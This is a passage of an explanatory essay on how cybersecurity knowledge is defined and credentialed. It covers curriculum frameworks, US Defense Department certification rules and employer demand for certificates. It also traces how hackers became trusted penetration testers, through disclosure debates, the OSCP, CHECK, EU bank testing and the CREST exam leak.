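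Britain's Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, or CyBOK, is closer to a reference book. *A Framework for Mapping Organisational Workforce Knowledge Profile in Cyber Security* (Nautiyal and Rashid, 2024) describes how it was made. The project team spent nine months in 2017 consulting academics and practitioners and examining textbooks, conferences and certification programmes, then divided the field into 19 knowledge areas. Specialists wrote a chapter on each, and other experts and the public reviewed the drafts. More than 115 experts took part, and reviewers sent in over 1,600 comments. CyBOK included only knowledge that the field already broadly accepted as fundamental.

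The British government's National Cyber Security Centre uses CyBOK to certify degrees. It began certifying them before CyBOK existed, using criteria that relied on a framework from a professional body, the Institute of Information Security Professionals (IISP). By 2018 it had fully certified 14 degrees. A university now lists the concepts taught in each module and finds each one in CyBOK's "knowledge trees", which divide an area into topics and subtopics. It must show that its degree covers the relevant trees down to the second level. A degree in digital forensics, for example, need not cover hardware security in the same depth as one for engineers. Employers can use this mapping to see how two certified degrees differ.

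### How much of security is about people?

Human factors is the study of how people deal with security, including why they reuse passwords, fall for fraudulent emails or work around rules that get in their way. How much weight the subject gets depends heavily on which group wrote the syllabus.

Hallett, Larson and Rashid measured this for four frameworks in *Mirror, Mirror, On the Wall*. They broke each framework into its smallest topics, assigned each topic to one of CyBOK's 19 areas, and counted the topics in each area. The first column below adds up their counts for the four areas that CyBOK groups as human, organisational and regulatory: human factors, risk management, law, and privacy. The last row shows what each share would be if all 19 areas had equal weight.

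| Framework | All four areas | Human factors | Risk management and governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSEC2017 | 33% | 11% | 9% |
| National Cyber Security Centre master's criteria | 27% | 8% | 11% |
| IISP | 33% | 3% | 25% |
| NICE (2017) | 35% | under 1% | 16% |
| CyBOK, equal weights | 21% | 5% | 5% |

About a third of the topics in each of CSEC2017, NICE and the IISP's framework are non-technical. The CISSP exam is similar, at 33% by Nautiyal and Rashid's count, while the figure for the CISM, ISACA's certificate for managers, is 75%. But the three frameworks differ greatly in which non-technical topics they cover. Human factors is the largest area in CSEC2017 and almost absent from NICE, while a quarter of all topics in the IISP's framework are about risk management.

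Who wrote each document probably explains much of this. Human factors is an established research subject, so a task force of academics would be likely to include it. The NICE framework was based on existing jobs, and few employers hire someone solely to make security easier for staff to use. The IISP represents practitioners, many of whom assess risk for a living. None of the NSA's current units is devoted to human factors. The subject appears in the unit on fundamentals, in a list of threats that also includes malware and natural phenomena. A student who learns to see people as a threat will tend to recommend more training and stricter rules, while one who has studied why people make mistakes may redesign the login page.

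Hallett and colleagues based these figures on counts of topics, so a subject that takes a whole term counts the same as one that takes an hour. They also had to judge where each topic belonged, though when a second member of the team sorted a tenth of the topics again, the two versions agreed well (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The choice of CyBOK as the standard matters more. Rashid helped to define its scope, and measuring other frameworks against its 19 areas assumes that its boundaries are in the right places. Only 206 of the 630 knowledge statements in NICE fitted any CyBOK area. The rest covered topics such as algorithms, databases, locked cabinets and intelligence gathering, which NICE lists as knowledge security workers need but CyBOK leaves to other fields.

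The people who run a formal procedure for reaching agreement can still influence its result. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (Sherman, Herman and colleagues, 2020) describes how 36 experts were recruited to choose the core ideas for two tests of students' understanding. The experts rated topics anonymously over several rounds, so that strong personalities could not dominate. Many arrived determined to include a favourite subject, such as policy, forensics or malware. After the first round pointed towards "adversarial thinking", or reasoning about what an attacker might do, the organisers restarted one of the two panels with an explicit focus on it. All five final concepts were aspects of adversarial thinking. That may well be the right core for the subject, but the later rounds are weak evidence for it, since the organisers had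 already told one panel to focus on it.

### Keeping a common standard current

The case for a common body of knowledge is mostly practical. Without one, two universities can give the same degree name to quite different courses, and an employer has to read both syllabuses to learn how they differ. Shared terms also help employers and educators discuss which skills are missing. Dkaidek and Rashid blame the shortage of security workers partly on the lack of standard terminology, but they do not measure its effect. New programmes gain most, because a lecturer setting up a course alone can start from a list that specialists have already debated.

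Spafford feared that the NSA's standards were keeping universities from agreeing on their own curriculum. Such a curriculum, CSEC2017, appeared nine years after he wrote this, so the standards did not prevent one, though they may have delayed it.

A written standard can also outlast the technology it describes. The 1994 training standard, which covered the choice between dial-up and dedicated lines, was still a condition of the NSA's designation in 2012. CSEC2017 may be ageing in the same way. Its task force expected a review within five years, but Dkaidek and Rashid, whose work CyBOK funded, found no public sign of one. The task force's work did lead to a version for two-year colleges in 2020.

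Defenders reply that these frameworks can be updated, as software is. Anyone may propose a change to CyBOK, and its board considers the proposals. The second version, in July 2021, added applied cryptography and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as intended, and substantially revised the chapter on network security. The old version stays available, so a university can state which one its degree follows. In 2020 NIST separated the NICE framework's short main document from its long lists of tasks and skills so that it could update the lists on their own. By 2023 it had proposed a new role for dealing with insider threats.

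Issuing a new version updates the document sooner than it changes what colleges teach. About two years after the NSA's workshops on Knowledge Units, the Defense Department could report only that more than half of the centres had matched their courses to them. Each revision creates more of the paperwork that drove Purdue away, now at several hundred colleges. Yearly revisions keep staff busy matching courses to lists, but if revisions are ten years apart, students learn about obsolete equipment.

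Artificial intelligence has made it harder to decide what a security professional must know. In February 2024 the National Science Foundation, working with the NSA's programme, began to set out what security students should learn about AI. More than 200 people contributed, according to *CyberAI* (2025), which describes two courses of study, one on securing AI systems and the other on using AI for security. The contributors had six months for work that can take years, and according to slides from NIST (2026), AI was changing faster than they could develop the material. The units for the second course, as CAE Community (2025) lists them, range from mathematics and the basics of machine learning to offensive uses of AI. The mathematics will probably need little revision, but a unit on offensive uses could be out of date before its first students graduate.

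## How did certificates become conditions of employment?

In August 2004 the US Defense Department (DoD) issued Directive 8570, which required certification for everyone who managed the security of its computer systems or had privileged access to them. Privileged access lets a person change how a system works, for example by creating accounts or reconfiguring a firewall. According to *Training and Educating the DoD Cybersecurity Workforce* (Wagner and Olechnowicz, 2011), the directive affected more than 100,000 military personnel, civilian employees and contractors.

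The department could not have named everyone who did its security work. *Improving the Cyber Workforce* (Bieber, 2008) reports that its personnel databases had no field for such work in 2005, and that an unknown number of people did it on top of another job. Each part of the department trained its own staff, and the other parts did not recognize its "certifications".

### The Defense Department's list

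The department decided to use certificates already on the market instead of writing its own exam. DoD's *Information Assurance Workforce Improvement Program* (2005), the manual for the directive, divided jobs into technical and management categories with three levels each. It named 13 certificates from five organisations:

| Level | Technical jobs | Management jobs |
|---|---|---|
| I | A+, Network+, SSCP | Security+, GISF, GSLC |
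| II | Security+, GSEC, SCNP, SSCP | CISSP, CISM, GSLC |
| III | CISSP, CISA, SCNA, GSE | CISSP, CISM, GSLC |

A worker needed only one certificate from the right cell. A+ and Network+ are CompTIA exams for general computer technicians, and the SSCP is an ISC2 certificate for technical staff. The four certificates whose names begin with G belong to SANS.

The rule applied whatever a person's job title, so a mechanic or infantry soldier who looked after a unit's computers for a few hours a week needed a certificate just as a full-time administrator did. New staff had six months to get one, and technical staff could not use privileged access unsupervised until they held at least a level I certificate. Those who missed the deadline lost their access unless a senior official granted a waiver, which could last up to six months. Existing staff had up to four years to get certified. The department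 paid for its own employees' training and exams, but contractors had to hold the certificate before they started. New civilian employees and contractors had to accept certification as a "condition of employment".

Technical staff also had to pass a practical evaluation on the job and earn a certificate for the operating system they looked after. The department therefore never treated a general security exam as enough to show that someone could do technical work.

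Exam bodies also had to gain accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024 within two years, and some did not yet have it. Wagner and Olechnowicz worked at IDA, a research institute that assessed the certificates for the department. They write that the main exam bodies improved their courses and questions after dealing with IDA's researchers, so that candidates had to apply knowledge instead of reciting it. They were describing their own institute's influence, but a customer with 100,000 people to certify could plausibly obtain changes that individual candidates could not.

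### A guaranteed supply of candidates

The directive gave the exam bodies a steady supply of customers. In December 2010, for example, Air Force officials asked a training squadron in Mississippi to prepare airmen for the Security+ exam before they deployed. The course opened three months later with places for 1,297 students a year, according to the U.S. Air Force's *New Security+ certification course offered at Keesler AFB* (2011). The department also paid its employees' annual fees, so the exam bodies could count on renewals.

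Certification still ran well behind schedule. The department aimed to certify 10% of the workforce covered by the directive, then 40%, 70% and 100%. According to Bieber (2011), in *Certification in DoD*, it reached 11%, 23%, 46% and, seven years after the directive, 58%.

Contractors may have adjusted sooner. In a survey of 482 people at one military exercise, reported in Bieber's earlier slides, 74% of contractors held a related certificate, compared with 18% of active-duty personnel. Contractors had to be certified in advance, a requirement the department had added to its purchasing rules in January 2008. Contractors were also nearly twice as likely to have a related degree, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

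Bieber also collected remarks from around the department. One manager feared that certified staff would leave to become contractors. Another person knew people who had "passed the test but can't do the job", and a third looked forward to replacing the poorly informed staff assigned to protect the network. In response to the fear of losing staff, Bieber reported that commands that certified their people kept at least 80% of them, compared with 10% or less elsewhere. These figures do not show that certification improved retention, because a well-run command might be better both at getting people through exams and at keeping them.

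### Other ways to qualify

DoD (2015) cancelled Directive 8570 and began a new series of rules numbered 8140. The old manual and its list of certificates stayed in force until February 2023, when DoD's *Cyberspace Workforce Qualification and Management Program* (2023) replaced them. The new manual uses detailed work roles, much like those in the NICE framework, and sets up to three levels of proficiency for each.

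People can now meet the basic requirement with a certificate, a relevant degree or an approved training course. A course or certificate must cover at least 70% of the core tasks and knowledge for the role. A degree or course must be less than five years old, unless the person has worked in the field more or less continuously since. In *DOD 8140 Deep Dive*, Isnor (2026) counted 61 accepted certificates, 214 government courses and more than 3,500 colleges and universities whose degrees could qualify.

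Military and civilian staff have nine months to meet this requirement and a year to qualify on the job, including supervised work where appropriate. Experience can replace the degree, course or certificate only for civilian employees who were already in post in February 2023 and have none of the three, so self-taught newcomers still need a credential, however skilled they are.

The change matters less for contractors. They must meet the basic requirement on their first day, and need not qualify on the job unless their contract says so. Firms can probably still prove this most easily with a certificate that other employers also recognise. Parts of the department may set stricter rules, such as requiring two of the three qualifications.

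Under a memo from Gorak (2025), a senior official in the department's information office, people in some supporting roles can take a single introductory course, Cyber 101, instead of earning a certificate. The department's list of roles now also includes a more technical one, a specialist in testing and evaluating AI. People in the department's data and AI jobs have until February 2028 to meet the basic requirement.

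Keeping exams matched to jobs has become harder. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Shifts Cyber Workforce Strategy to Prioritize Skills Over Pedigree*, Gorak said the department could revise roles every 90 days and had changed more than half of them in two years, while ISC2 updates its programmes every three years. In July 2025, the department retired an AI tool it had been using in its work on certificates and asked human experts to match certificates to roles and levels.

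### Why private employers ask for certificates

Government rules reach private firms through contracts. A contractor quoted in ISC2's *Certifications Key to Unlocking DoD 8140 Compliance* (2025) had already seen the new rules written into contracts and was "pushing that down to subcontractors". ISC2 profits from demand for certificates and chose whom to quote, but the 2005 manual did require new contracts to specify certification. Insurers could press for certificates in the same way, though there is no good evidence that they do.

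Certificates also help recruiters who cannot judge technical skill to narrow down applications. Suppose 200 people apply for a job and 40 of them could do it well. If 60% of the capable applicants and 30% of the others hold a certificate, rejecting everyone without one leaves 24 capable people and 48 others. The share of capable applicants rises from 20% to 33%, which saves interviewers time, but 16 capable people are rejected.

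The filter weakens as certificates spread. If 90% of the capable applicants and 80% of the others held one, it would leave 36 capable people and 128 others, so only 22% of those left would be capable. A recruiter might then ask for a second certificate. These numbers are invented, but they show how a filter that helps each employer can lead applicants to collect more and more credentials.

People still do most of this screening. *What Cybersecurity Students Will Need to Navigate a Chaotic Job Market* (Castillo, 2025) describes an ISC2 survey of 929 hiring managers, in which managers and human resources staff screened about 87% of applications. Human resources staff working with software screened the other 13%. A person with a checklist is therefore more likely than a program to reject an applicant who lacks the expected certificate.

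### Required or merely mentioned?

For *What Skills Do Cyber Security Professionals Need?* (2025), Ullah, Ye and colleagues collected 12,161 adverts from American and Australian job sites in June and July 2022. They counted keywords with a script and found that in 50.2% of the adverts the employer expected some kind of professional certificate.

That figure may be too high. The search terms included job titles, such as analyst and auditor, and the names of eight certificates. If the script used the certificate names to find adverts, the sample contains too many adverts that mention a certificate.

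The study's totals for individual certificates are unusable because they repeat the totals from its table of technical skills. For example, the CISSP and the phrase "information security" both have a total of 995. The figures for Dice, an American site, do not have this problem. Of 3,700 adverts there, 907 (about a quarter) named the CISSP. The CISA, CISM and CEH each appeared in about 8%.

Employers asked for much the same certificates whatever the job. Even adverts for testers named the CISSP 136 times, compared with 81 for the OSCP, the practical exam for penetration testers. This suggests many employers asked for the best-known certificate instead of the most relevant one.

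None of these counts separates a requirement from a mention. A keyword search counts "CISSP required", "CISSP preferred" and "we will pay for your CISSP" alike. The same problem affects an older figure from NIST, which reported about 215,371 openings "requesting" certificates such as Security+ and the CISSP in 2018. To measure requirements, researchers would have to read the adverts, or find out whether employers had hired anyone without the certificate they asked for.

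In an ISC2 survey released in October 2022, 55% of security professionals said their employer required a certificate not tied to a particular manufacturer's products, and 38% said their employer required one that was. People who answer ISC2's surveys are probably more likely than others to work where certificates matter.

Castillo reports that 89% of the hiring managers would consider only people with a security certificate, but also that managers saw certificates as "nice to have". These findings are hard to reconcile. If the managers meant that they would consider someone whose only qualification was a certificate, the 89% is not evidence that certificates were required.

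### Entry-level jobs that need five years' experience

In the same survey, 38% of hiring managers said they required the CISA for entry-level jobs, though ISACA awards it only to people with at least five years' experience. Newcomers would need years of experience to get a job meant for people without it. ISC2 itself called this a "catch-22" and described many requirements for entry-level and junior jobs as difficult or impossible to meet.

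Some of these managers may have meant that a candidate should have passed the exam, which can be done before gaining the required experience. Others may use "entry-level" for a first job in security after several years in accounting or computing. But some were probably confused about what the certificates are, since the three that managers considered essential for junior candidates included CompTIA's Advanced Security Practitioner (CASP+).

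The Defense Department's old list avoided the worst of this contradiction. It listed the CISSP at the top technical level, where people normally had seven years' experience, and A+ or Network+ for beginners. In 2008 the department also began accepting Associates, who had passed the CISSP exam but not yet earned the title. Private employers could remove the contradiction the same way, by asking only for the exam.

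ISC2 has a commercial interest in a different remedy, a beginners' certificate called Certified in Cybersecurity, which it introduced in 2022. This was another of the three certificates that managers in its survey called essential. Newcomers can actually obtain it, but it adds an exam to the path into a field that many people used to enter without one.

### Hiring for skills

Some employers see little value in a long list of certificates, according to Axios' *Employers warn cyber job seekers away from certification "alphabet soup"* (December 2022). Dray Agha, a manager at the security firm Huntress, thought people needed a certificate only when they specialised. Many of his best applicants had taught themselves to analyse malicious software or wrote about security online. Agha pointed out that a long list partly shows who could afford the certificates.

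Clar Rosso, then head of ISC2, took the opposite view, telling Axios that many employers consider certificates a great equaliser because they establish a baseline of knowledge. Both views can be right. A certificate costs much less than a degree and can help someone with no contacts in the field, but one that costs several hundred dollars is still harder for poor applicants to get.

Skills-based hiring means choosing people for the skills they can demonstrate, with less weight on degrees and other credentials. Gorak described the 8140 rules this way, telling GovCIO Media & Research that "people who can actually do the job" mattered more than their pedigree. The requirement to qualify on the job fits this description, but the rest of the policy mostly widens the choice of credentials.

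There is little evidence yet on results. Gorak said that the department had cut its vacancies by thousands while replacing about 10,000 people who left each year. But this was before the new manual's first deadline for qualifying staff, in February 2025, so the manual is unlikely to explain the whole drop. A hiring freeze began that month, and cyber jobs did not get a general exemption until September, so later vacancy figures are also hard to interpret.

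By February 2026 the department had collected reports on 92,000 of the 133,000 people then in scope, according to Isnor. It knew the status of those 92,000, but some of them may not have been qualified. Contractors were not yet counted, and the department had cancelled a pending change to its purchasing rules that would have dealt with them.

The rest of the federal government has also done little to measure what works. GAO, the congressional watchdog, reported in 2025 that agencies needed to know more about which of their efforts to recruit and train cyber staff were effective. According to ExecutiveGov, nine agencies had evaluated some of the costs, benefits or performance of their programmes, but most lacked the data. The 2023 national workforce strategy had not required evaluations. Even a full set might not have isolated the effect of hiring for skills, because it would have covered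 many kinds of programme.

### How many workers are missing?

Employers, colleges and exam bodies often justify new courses and certificates by pointing to a shortage of security workers. In late 2022 the non-profit CyberSeek counted more than 769,000 open security jobs in the United States, with enough candidates to fill 68% of them. Taken literally, that means a shortage of about 246,000 people.

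A count of openings is a poor measure of a shortage. Employers advertise when people change jobs, so a field with high turnover has many openings even if each is filled quickly. Some adverts ask for a qualification that almost no suitable applicant has, such as a CISA for a beginner's job, and those jobs can stay open while capable people are looking for work. If employers dropped certificates they did not need, more people would qualify with the skills they already have, and the shortage would shrink.

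In ISC2's 2022 workforce study, nearly 70% of the practitioners surveyed said their organisation did not have enough security staff. Most workers would probably welcome more colleagues, and the answer does not show whether the employer had the money to hire them. ISC2 also benefits when potential entrants to the field believe that jobs are plentiful. This is a reason to look for figures from organisations with less to gain, though not a reason to think the survey dishonest.

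Official counts are not necessarily better. FedScoop reported that federal agencies told GAO they had at least 63,934 cyber employees in April 2024, who cost $9.3 billion, and 4,151 contractors, who cost $5.2 billion. That is about $145,000 per employee and $1.25 million per contractor, a gap so large that the agencies had almost certainly missed most of their contractors. GAO called the figures "incomplete and unreliable". Without a reliable count of their current security workers, the agencies cannot say with much confidence how many more they need.

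There may still be a real shortage, probably of experienced people, and GAO notes that federal bodies continue to describe a persistent one. In 2025, while employers were reporting trouble finding staff, recent computer science graduates in the United States had one of the highest unemployment rates of any group of new graduates. More certificates for beginners would do little to fix that, because these graduates lack a first job.

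## How did hackers become accredited penetration testers?

A client that hires a penetration tester must let a stranger break into its systems and trust that person to report every weakness and tell nobody else. In the early 1990s, few companies would have taken that risk with a hacker. By the early 2000s, many were eager to, and hackers had won their trust without having to pass an exam. AI red-teamers also attack a system so that its owner can repair it, which makes penetration testing the closest precedent for their work.

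### A reputation without an exam

Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats*, a 2022 history based on archives and dozens of interviews, gives two reasons for the change. Hackers started publishing the flaws they found, and they persuaded the public to see hackers differently.

Much of the publishing happened on Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin started in November 1993. Until then, warnings usually came from the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, which processed reports of flaws and issued advisories that were often vague. Bugtraq at first had no such intermediary. Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs*, a shortened version of the history, quotes an early reader, a mathematician at the University of Florida, who was glad to get the facts "without a bunch of legal noise". Soon people with NASA email addresses were discussing flaws with people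 writing from domains such as crimelab.com.

A hacker with no degree, employer or certificate could prove their skill to strangers by publishing a flaw, because any reader with the same software could test it. Sellers of good products in Akerlof's market have no such way to prove their quality. Hackers found it harder to prove their character, because someone who broke into other people's computers could write an equally expert post.

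Hackers tried to answer that doubt with labels. Shaw's *Which Hat Is DilDog Wearing?* (2000), a GIAC practical assignment, gives the definitions then in use. A white-hat hacker who finds a flaw tells the company that makes the software, while a black-hat hacker exploits it for bad ends. Groups such as the L0pht, in Boston, had started a debate about a third label, the grey hat, for people in between.

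Anyone could call themselves a white hat, so the label alone was weak evidence of character. Some hackers also replaced their pseudonyms with their real names. One told Goerzen and Coleman that the reason was to get credit for past work, but a real name also gave a hacker a reputation to lose.

Journalists carried the message to people who would never read Bugtraq. The Cult of the Dead Cow, a group whose motto was "Global domination through media saturation", released Back Orifice, a program that let people with little skill take over a Windows computer remotely. Goerzen and Coleman, in *Hacking Security*, describe such releases as a way of hacking media narratives as well as software. Press coverage also helped inside companies, and InfoWorld's *Anti-hacking method of full disclosure under attack* mentions readers who had used its columnists' work to get their managers to take security seriously.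 Koch's *The Other Side Of The Story* (2000) reports that by September 2000 the *New York Times* had profiled Peiter Zatko, the L0pht's best-known member, and President Clinton had invited him to advise the White House.

### The dispute over disclosure

Vendors disliked all this. They often dismissed flaws as "theoretical" and told customers that the only danger came from the hackers. In March 1997, for example, the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT. Microsoft replied that this was not a security flaw and only showed why customers should protect their administrator accounts. The reply had some merit, because the tool needed administrator access, but Microsoft was then marketing NT as more secure than its rival Unix.

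A better objection was that publishing a flaw helps attackers before customers can protect themselves. Some critics went further and called the pressure on vendors extortion. Events in 1999 gave some support to the objection about attackers. In December 1998, a hacker magazine had described problems in ColdFusion, a program for running websites, without giving detailed instructions. The L0pht published working attack code for it in April 1999, and vandals then seem to have defaced more websites each day.

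Supporters of publishing flaws, which hackers called full disclosure, answered that criminals often knew about a flaw already, and that administrators could not defend against flaws they hadn't been told about. They also thought vendors would fix little until someone embarrassed them. Both sides could be right, because publishing a flaw can help unskilled attackers, but skilled ones can keep exploiting it if it stays secret.

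By the early 2000s hackers and vendors had worked out a compromise called coordinated disclosure. A hacker who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and waits for a fix before publishing, but may publish anyway if the vendor does not take the problem seriously. Customers are less exposed while they wait for the fix, and the vendor still has a reason to hurry.

The arrangement depends on the vendor having someone to receive the report. In Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026), 65% of the hackers surveyed had at some point kept a flaw to themselves because there was no clear way to report it. Bugcrowd has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells companies a way to receive such reports, but the problem is plausible for any small vendor without a security team.

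Employers were changing their minds about hackers in the same years. In 2000 the L0pht merged with @stake, a new security firm that advertised the hackers on its payroll. Clients could now sign a contract with a company and complain to its managers, which was difficult with a group of people known by nicknames. In 2002 Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company recruited some of its critics, a policy that a member of the L0pht summed up as "If you can't beat them, hire them". One recruit, Window Snyder, who had worked at @stake, started a conference that brought hackers to Microsoft.

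This history comes largely from the hackers, including the claim to Goerzen and Coleman that Microsoft had stonewalled. A participant writing in the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Wearing Many Hats* thought the two had captured the period very well, with one small correction about early campaigns against surveillance. Demand also helped, as the dotcom boom and then the attacks of September 11, 2001 created security jobs. Goerzen and Coleman accept this, but doubt that employers would have considered hackers for those jobs without the previous decade's work. That is hard to test, though the L0pht's years of published findings must have made it easier to hire than most groups.

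Some hackers did not want to take part. Members of an "anti-security" movement thought only the underground should know about flaws, and broke into white-hat professionals' computers to make the point.

### What a client can check

A public record of discoveries could get a famous hacker hired, but most clients were choosing between testers they had never heard of. Tanczer interviewed security experts about hackers and found that the experts used accepted identities and behaviour to decide who belonged in the field. Clients outside the field, such as banks and government departments, needed something they could check for themselves.

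The OSCP, sold by the training company OffSec, tests skill. According to OffSec's guide to the current version, a candidate has 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into six computers on a private network while a proctor watches. Three of the computers stand alone and are worth 20 points each, ten for getting in and ten for taking full control. The other three form a Windows network worth 40 points. The pass mark is 70, so a candidate who takes full control of all three stand-alone computers has 60 points and must also get into at least one computer on the Windows network to pass.

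The candidate then has another 24 hours to submit a report detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat every attack. A missing screenshot can reduce the points for a computer to zero. The detail matters because the report is usually all that a client receives, and the client's engineers need to reproduce a flaw in order to fix it.

The exam differs from the job in two ways that matter to a client. Candidates know that the computers are vulnerable, so passing does not show that they can tell a secure system from one whose flaw they have missed. They can also restore the computers to their original state at least 24 times, whereas a tester who crashes a hospital's booking system cannot undo it. OffSec also bans AI chatbots and automatic attack tools because it wants to measure the candidate's own skill, so the exam will resemble the job less as AI does more of the work.

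OffSec sets no prerequisites for the OSCP, so it suits self-taught hackers. But passing it is no evidence that someone is honest, and the exam doesn't affect who pays if a penetration test goes wrong.

The British government checks penetration testers more thoroughly, through a scheme called CHECK run by its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* describes it as the scheme for authorised tests of public bodies and critical national infrastructure. It is mandatory for government systems that hold classified data, according to Cradduck (2025) in *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025*, published by a testing firm. The early scheme relied on practical exams called "Assault courses", which covered subjects such as Unix, Windows NT and firewalls. Under NCSC's *CHECK Service Provision Guidelines*, a firm could start work once one of its staff had qualified as a team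 leader.

NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, not just an exam pass. To get the title, a team leader must still pass an exam, such as one from CREST, a non-profit body that accredits testing firms as well as people. Every tester must hold government security clearance, and a team leader needs a record of satisfied customers. The firm itself must have Cyber Essentials Plus, a certificate for basic defences, on all systems that hold client data. It must also submit two recent reports by its proposed team leader, according to The Cyber Scheme's *Becoming a CHECK Provider* (2025).

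Contracts must allow the NCSC to see the final report. This gives firms a reason to do careful work, because the NCSC reads reports from many firms and can recognise a poor one better than most clients. But even an expert reader cannot tell what a tester missed unless somebody else tests the same system.

Another rule applies when a client asks for a test that the firm knows will not reveal how vulnerable the system is. The firm must explain this and suggest an alternative. If the client goes ahead anyway, the firm must record its advice and the client's decision in the report. The standard's requirements for firms do not mention insurance, although each firm also signs a separate agreement with the NCSC.

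### Testing a bank in secret

An ordinary penetration test often examines one system. Financial regulators wanted to know whether a whole bank could withstand a determined attacker, so they developed intelligence-led tests, including CBEST in Britain and TIBER-EU in the European Union. One team studies who might attack the bank and how. A red team then imitates those attackers on the bank's live systems, using technical attacks and deceiving staff. Almost nobody at the bank knows about the test, because defenders who expected an attack would be unusually alert.

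The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), passed in 2022, requires the financial firms that regulators select to undergo such a test at least every three years. Under Article 27, testers must be "of the highest suitability and reputability" and have specific expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red-teaming. They must provide an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the test's risks, and carry professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. They must also either be certified by an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework.

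The word "or" means that the article does not require certification at all. Unlike the US Defense Department's manual, DORA names no certificates.

"Highest suitability" is too vague to check, so the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which follows the TIBER-EU method, sets specific requirements. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red-teaming, and at least two more testers with two years each. Between them they must have taken part in five earlier assignments. The provider must supply five references, the team's CVs and copies of whatever certifications are appropriate under "recognised market standards". This gives exam bodies back some of the influence that Article 27 denied them, since a bank will probably look for the certificates that other banks accept.

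Independence gets more attention here than in CHECK. The red team must be separate from the people who supply the test's intelligence, and may not work for an intelligence provider that is also helping to defend the bank. With the regulator's approval, a financial firm can use its own staff as testers, but it must bring in outsiders for every third test. The largest banks must always use outsiders. The regulator's test managers follow each stage, so a bank cannot quietly choose a lenient tester.

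| | OSCP | CHECK | EU tests of financial firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Practical exam and written report | Professional title; two past reports from a proposed team leader | Years of experience and five earlier assignments |
| Character | No check | Security clearance; satisfied customers for team leaders | Five references; certification or a code of conduct |
| Insurance | None | None in the standard's rules for firms | Cover for misconduct and negligence |
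| Independence | No check | Testers may do CHECK work for only one CHECK firm | Separation from the bank's defenders and from the intelligence team |

The stricter routes rely more on a tester's past work, which is harder to fake than an exam result but shuts out newcomers. A new firm can, however, earn its five references from ordinary penetration tests. The regulation also allows a bank that cannot find testers who meet every requirement to hire others, if it takes and records steps to reduce the extra risk.

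### The leaked exam notes

CREST's exams matter because other organisations rely on them. Passing either of its two advanced exams, on infrastructure or web applications, counts towards becoming a CHECK team leader. CREST says a pass "merely demonstrates technical competence", and it would not demonstrate that if candidates could pass by memorising answers.

In August 2020 someone posted files about CREST's exams on GitHub and Dropbox. Many carried the branding of NCC Group, a large British testing firm and CREST member. *NCC Group's internal training data*, in Computing, reports that some were in a folder marked "cheatsheets", and that one note offered a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time". NCC Group replied that the files mixed old training material with documents unrelated to the company. CREST said the small amount of real exam material was out of date.

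CREST nevertheless refreshed the exams and hired an investigator with no previous connection to CREST, NCC Group or the security industry. The NCSC also took part in the inquiry, which lasted a year. Muncaster reports in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* that the investigator interviewed 22 people in confidence and found that 25 of about 400 files were of concern. On two occasions between 2012 and 2014, NCC Group employees and candidates had broken CREST's code of conduct and their promises not to discuss the exams. One employee had talked about the exams improperly, and another person had written notes based on them.

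CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as their employer. The breaches fell short of its threshold for expulsion, so it imposed new requirements on the firm's security and procedures instead. NCC Group (2021) accepted them and stressed that the inquiry had found no evidence that the company knew of the breaches or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage. PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* adds that nobody established who had posted the files.

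The finding about unfair advantage is weaker than it sounds, because a candidate who had studied a copy of the exam six years earlier would have looked much like one who had prepared well. Practical exams are especially vulnerable to leaks, because realistic targets take a lot of work to build and a candidate who describes even one gives away a large part of the test. Sharing a few questions from an exam with hundreds of short ones reveals less of it.

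Critics also questioned whether CREST could judge one of its own members. The chair of its British arm was a director at NCC Group, though he withdrew from the inquiry. A panel from CREST's executive, which the member firms elect, considered the investigator's report and decided what to recommend. Ian Glover, CREST's president, pointed out that every member pays the same fee whatever its size, so CREST would lose no more by expelling a large firm than a small one. But a large firm presumably buys more exams. CREST kept the investigator's full report confidential, so outsiders had to trust its account of the evidence. The Pwnie Awards, a mock prize, ridiculed CREST for this secrecy in *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Most Epic Fail* (2021).

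CREST promised clearer guidance on how members may train candidates, and members must now make declarations about their training material when they seek accreditation. Glover announced his retirement in July 2021, after almost 13 years as president, according to CREST's *The Script Bulletin* (2021).

The affair supports accrediting firms as well as people. An individual who leaks an exam can lose a certificate, but the firm decides how to train its staff, and an accrediting body can tell it to change. Accreditation also gives clients somewhere to complain. CREST's *Complaints Process* (2022) lets them report a member firm and bars anyone already involved in the matter from deciding it. But accreditation also means that a body disciplines the members it depends on. Brian Honan, a security consultant, told Muncaster that the industry lacked ways to hold certification bodies to account.

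### Paying for the finding

Bug bounties avoid most of these difficulties. A company announces which of its systems outsiders may attack and pays people who report real flaws. It does not have to judge a hacker's skill in advance, because its own engineers can reproduce the flaw before it pays. Bugtraq's readers judged strangers in much the same way, by testing what they posted. Hackers of that generation helped to invent bounty programmes.

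Bug bounty work requires no credential, so it is open to people whom CHECK or DORA would exclude. In Bugcrowd's survey, 92% of hackers were 34 or younger and 66% hacked part time. Of those surveyed, 48% said that hacking had helped them get a job, so a record of accepted reports seems to work as a credential. Because Bugcrowd is a bounty company, hackers who had given up on bounties would be less likely to appear in its survey.

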